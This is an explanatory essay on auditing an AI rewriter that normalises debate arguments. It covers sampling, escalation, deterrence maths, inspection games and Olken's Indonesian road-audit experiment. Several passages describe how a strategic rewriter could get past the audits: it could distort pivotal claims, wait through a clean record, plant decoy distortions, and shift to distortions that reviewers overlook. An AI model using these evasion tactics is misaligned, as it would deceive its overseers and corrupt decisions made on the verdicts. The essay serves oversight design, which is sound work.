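Waiting for audits delays some verdicts. If each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of being audited, a debate with ten arguments has a chance of $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of including at least one audit. Roughly 80 of the 200 verdicts would therefore have to wait for a reviewer. An organisation that can't accept so many delays could hold back only the verdicts that would be hard to reverse.

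Once a second reader confirms a distortion, someone should correct the claim in the same plain style and give the corrected debate to a judge who hasn't seen the original. If the judge is an AI, the organisation can have it judge both versions several times to estimate how much the distortion changed each side's chance of winning. An unchanged verdict doesn't prove the distortion was harmless, because it may matter only in combination with another distortion in the debate.

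### Nine more audits, then fifty

The organisation should therefore look further after a finding. A simple escalation rule would be:

1. Suspend the verdict and check the other nine arguments in the debate.
2. Check 50 more of the rewriter's recent rewrites, drawn at random from other debates.

The debate comes first because distortions probably cluster. The 50 random audits test for widespread tampering. They have about a 72% chance of catching at least one distortion if the rewriter distorts 5% of its work, but only about a 10% chance if it distorts eight of 2,000 rewrites, so finding none would not rule out tampering.

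Applying this rule to every distortion would use too much of the review budget. By the earlier guess, about 20 of 100 randomly audited rewrites are distorted, and reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.5 would notice ten. Checking nine more arguments for each of those ten would take 90 audits, nearly the whole budget again. It makes more sense to escalate only when the distortion looks pivotal.

If 2,000 rewrites contain eight pivotal distortions, and reviewers and second readers make errors at the rates assumed earlier, the audits produce an average of 0.43 confirmed reports of a pivotal distortion per period, including false ones. Each report leads to 59 more audits, so the rule uses about 25 audits per period on average. It uses none in roughly two periods out of three and more than half of the budget in the others. The organisation could keep a small reserve for the nine urgent audits and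 take the other 50 from the next period's budget.

Some random checks have to continue during an escalation. Otherwise, a strategic rewriter could plant an obvious distortion in an unimportant debate to keep the reviewers busy, then distort a pivotal claim while nobody was checking new work.

### Thirty-nine times the gain

An audit can also prevent distortions that it never finds, if the rewriter expects to lose more from being caught than it gains from getting away with it. Let $g$ be the rewriter's gain from an uncaught distortion and $L$ its loss from a caught one, which brings no gain. The probability of catching a single distortion is $q = fs$, the sampling rate times reviewer sensitivity. The rewriter's average return is

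$$(1-q)g - qL,$$

which is negative when

$$q > \frac{g}{g+L}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad L > \frac{1-q}{q}\,g.$$

With $f=5\%$ and $s=0.5$, $q$ is 2.5%, so the penalty has to be more than 39 times the gain.

| Sampling rate | Reviewer sensitivity | Chance of catching a distortion | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 50% | 1.25% | 79 times the gain |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 39 times the gain |
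| 5% | 100% | 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3 times the gain |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | the gain |

The top row shows the result when an escalation takes up half of the next period's random audits. The 50% sampling rate is the rate for high-stakes rewrites in an earlier example that allocated audits by stakes. This rate makes deterrence far easier for the claims that matter most.

A finding deters people only if it can lead to a penalty, so $q$ should also include the chance that the organisation acts on it. If second readers confirm only 90% of real distortions, $q$ falls to 2.25% and the penalty has to be about 43 times the gain.

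Reducing the gain is often easier than increasing the penalty. An organisation can remove one obvious source of $g$ by never rewarding the rewriter according to who wins the debate. It can also cancel any debate win that depended on a distortion, so that a cooperating debater has less to gain.

### Announcing the odds

An inspector can sometimes get better behaviour by announcing the odds of an inspection and sticking to them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector who has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspector commits to a probability of inspection for each period and lets a verifiable random device, such as a roulette wheel, decide. Extending a 1966 result by Michael Maschler, von Stengel shows that the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

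In a game with two periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain $g$, the inspector announces a one-in-three chance of inspecting in the first period and otherwise inspects in the second. Breaking the rules in the first period succeeds two times in three and brings the penalty one time in three, so the average return is $g/3$. Waiting also returns an average of $g/3$, because one time in three the inspection is already over and the second period is safe. If the inspector makes the first inspection very slightly more likely, the other side prefers to wait.

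If the inspector makes no commitment, the inspected party sometimes breaks the rules in the first period, because it knows that an inspector who expects good behaviour would rather save the inspection for later. A debate organisation could likewise be tempted to skip audits after several clean periods, when they begin to look like a waste of reviewers' time. Rolling dice in public proves that the selection is random, but the organisation also needs to commit credibly to checking the rewrites that the dice select.

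Compliance ends when the inspections run out. Deciding at random, separately for each rewrite, whether to inspect it avoids this, but $q > g/(g+L)$ must still hold for every rewrite.

Von Stengel's result depends on strong assumptions. The other side must know the odds and choose its best response to them, and an inspection must reveal any violation under way. An announcement won't affect accidental distortions.

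*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to large groups of people who may lie to get a larger payment, such as a welfare benefit. The auditor announces the audit probabilities, and the people settle into whichever stable pattern of reporting is worst for the auditor. In one example, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and a caught liar has to pay 4. If the auditor checks high claims with probability $p$, lying returns $2-4p$ on average and honesty returns 1, so lying is worthwhile when $p$ is below one quarter. If $p$ falls from just above one quarter to just below it, everyone entitled to the low payment switches from honesty to lying, so a small budget cut can have a very large effect.

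Liars can also protect one another, because if everybody makes the high claim, the auditors have to spread their checks over the whole population. If they can check at most a quarter of the population, universal lying is stable however they allocate the checks. A rewriter can't dilute uniform random audits this way, because all 2,000 rewrites are already in the draw. But it could dilute audits of flagged rewrites by adding harmless oddities that trigger the screen.

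Das and colleagues also show that larger penalties can replace audits. In their model, doubling the penalty lets the auditor halve the audit probability without changing anyone's incentives. They assume that an audit always exposes a lie and leave unreliable audits for future work, but audits of debate rewrites are normally unreliable.

### Roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on announced audits, which covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages received funding but before construction began, officials in randomly chosen areas learned that auditors would definitely come. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

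Olken measured theft by comparing the villages' official accounts with estimates of what the roads had actually cost. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. On average, 27.7% of the reported spending on the roads was missing in villages without the announcement and 19.2% in villages with it. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across several analyses of the data. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that this was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

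The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the reduction. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so corrections from those audits can't have caused it. Auditors had also visited some villages during construction, but Olken found no significant difference between these villages and the ones still waiting for their first visit.

This is good evidence that audits can deter people, but raising the probability of an audit from 4% to 100% still left about a fifth of the money unaccounted for. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or an improper tender, and were not enough to prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending in those audited villages fell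 to about 6%. In terms of the deterrence condition, $f$ was 100%, but $q$ was much lower because a visit often led to no punishment.

Some of the corruption may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials about eight points more likely. Overall, 30% of households had such work. Olken acknowledges that officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but he considers favouritism more likely. A strategic rewriter could respond to audits similarly. If the reviewers' form covers numbers, conditions and hedges but not emphasis, the rewriter has a reason to start changing the emphasis.

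Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, and missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall. Workers had a personal interest in their wages, while better materials would benefit everyone a little. Debaters' objections probably have the same limitation, since a debater has little reason to report a distortion that doesn't hurt its own side.

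### What would a rewriter lose?

Village officials can lose money, elections and their neighbours' respect. An AI rewriter can't lose any of these, so it isn't obvious what would count as a penalty for it.

The organisation could threaten to replace the rewriter after one confirmed pivotal distortion. Replacing it would limit the damage even if the rewriter didn't care about being replaced. But if the rewriter keeps distorting pivotal claims and reviewers have a 2.5% chance of catching each distortion, an average of 39 will get through before the first is caught.

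Replacement deters a rewriter only if the rewriter benefits from staying in service. A rewriter whose only goal is to distort verdicts gains nothing by behaving well forever, but it might behave well for a while to keep its chance of distorting a more important debate. A long clean record could therefore come from a faithful rewriter or from one that is waiting for such a debate.

Threats have no effect on a deployed model that doesn't take future consequences into account when it writes. A penalty can change such a model only through further training, as a negative reward. This works even if the model doesn't know the audit probabilities or anticipate the penalty. Training makes behaviour more common if it earns a higher reward on average, so $(1-q)g < qL$ is still the condition for training to discourage distortion.

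Very large penalties also make wrongly confirmed reports more damaging. At 0.25 such reports per period, a penalty of 39 times the gain $g$ would take nearly $10g$ per period from a perfectly faithful rewriter.

### Training on one rewrite in twenty

If people audit only one rewrite in 20, the rewriter receives only one in 20 of the penalties it would receive if they audited everything. The organisation can correct for this by dividing each penalty by the sampling rate. At $f=5\%$, a reviewer who finds a distortion then imposes a penalty of $20L$ instead of $L$. The average penalty per distortion is

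$$fs \times \frac{L}{f} = sL,$$

exactly what the same reviewers would impose if they checked every rewrite. Das and colleagues use the same correction in an algorithm that learns which audit policy works best. It tries one policy at a time and divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that policy.

When some rewrites are more likely to be audited than others, each penalty has to be divided by that rewrite's probability of an audit. A distortion found in a rewrite with a 50% chance of an audit counts double, and one found in a rewrite with a 1% chance counts 100 times. Weighting can't correct for a probability of zero, so every rewrite needs at least a small chance of an audit.

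The average comes out right, but individual penalties vary enormously. The standard deviation of the penalty for one distortion is

$$L\sqrt{\frac{s}{f}-s^2}.$$

With $s=0.5$, the standard deviation of the penalty per distortion is about $3.1L$ at a 5% sampling rate and $0.5L$ when people audit everything, while the average penalty is $0.5L$ in both cases. At the 5% rate, the chance of catching each distortion is $q=2.5\%$, so the first catch comes on average at the 40th distortion, and there is an 8% chance that the first 100 all go unpunished. If the rewriter makes eight pivotal distortions per period, 40 distortions take five periods and 10,000 rewrites. Training may strengthen a bad habit considerably in that time.

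Many training procedures also cap unusually large rewards or updates to keep learning stable. If the cap cuts a penalty of $20L$ to $5L$, the average penalty falls to a quarter of its intended value. The organisation should account for the weighted penalties when it sets the cap.

Penalising all distortions, including minor ones, gives a better signal. Reviewers would then catch about ten distortions per period instead of one pivotal distortion every five periods. This helps most if the rewriter makes pivotal distortions for the same reasons as minor ones, and less if it has learned to distort only what decides debates.

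The rewriter also needs a reward for removing style. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid every penalty is to copy the original.

### What reviewers miss

Dividing the penalty by the sampling rate makes up for the rewrites that nobody checked, but not for distortions that reviewers missed in the rewrites they checked, because those distortions receive no penalty.

Suppose reviewers notice 90% of reversed relations but only 20% of dropped conditions. After weighting, the average penalties are $0.9L$ and $0.2L$. If each distortion also adds $0.5L$ to the rewriter's reward, perhaps because an AI model that scores clarity rates the simpler text higher, then on average a reversal lowers the reward by $0.4L$ and a dropped condition raises it by $0.3L$. Training would teach the rewriter to stop reversing relations and to drop more conditions. The audits would find fewer distortions over time, and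 the organisation might conclude that the rewriter was improving.

The organisation can partly correct for missed distortions by planting some and measuring how many reviewers notice. If reviewers notice 20% of planted dropped conditions, it can divide the penalty for a dropped condition by 0.2 as well as by $f$, which restores the average penalty to $L$. The correction is only as accurate as the 20% estimate, and it can't help with kinds of distortion that nobody thought to plant or that reviewers never notice.

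The post *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes this kind of training in general form. When an AI system needs a person's judgement, it asks the person with a very small probability, such as 0.001%. The rest of the time, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. A rewriter trained this way would learn from a few audits what reviewers object to and apply that to all its rewrites.

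According to the post, if the predictor is good enough, any remaining failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that "also would have occurred with human oversight". Distortions that reviewers don't notice are the second kind, and a rewriter that predicts its reviewers perfectly has also learned what they overlook.

### Many small verdicts or one large one

Training on audits makes the most sense when there are many verdicts and each matters little. If the 200 debates decided which draft answers a customer-service system should prefer, eight wrong verdicts would do little harm, and the organisation could keep auditing and retraining until the error rate fell.

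But small errors can add up if they all push in the same direction. *Low stakes alignment* warns that thousands of minor changes, none of which looks dangerous, can make a situation much worse if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing. A rewriter that slightly favours one side in every debate could cause this kind of drift.

A rewriter's being faithful on average offers little protection when one verdict leads to an irreversible decision. It might be faithful in thousands of ordinary debates and distort only the one that decides whether to give an AI system control of a power grid. Past audits would give no warning, and retraining afterwards would come too late. Deterrence could fail too, because the distortion might leave the organisation unable to impose a penalty, which would make $L$ zero.

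For a decision like that, people have to check every argument before anyone acts, and one reading may not be enough. If each reviewer notices half of the distortions in what they read, five independent readings of all ten arguments would give about a 97% chance of catching the distortion that matters. That would take 50 audits, half of the period's budget, for a single debate. The real chance would be lower because reviewers tend to miss the same things. It would be sensible to also show the judge the original wording of the decisive claims, although some of the debaters' style will come with it.
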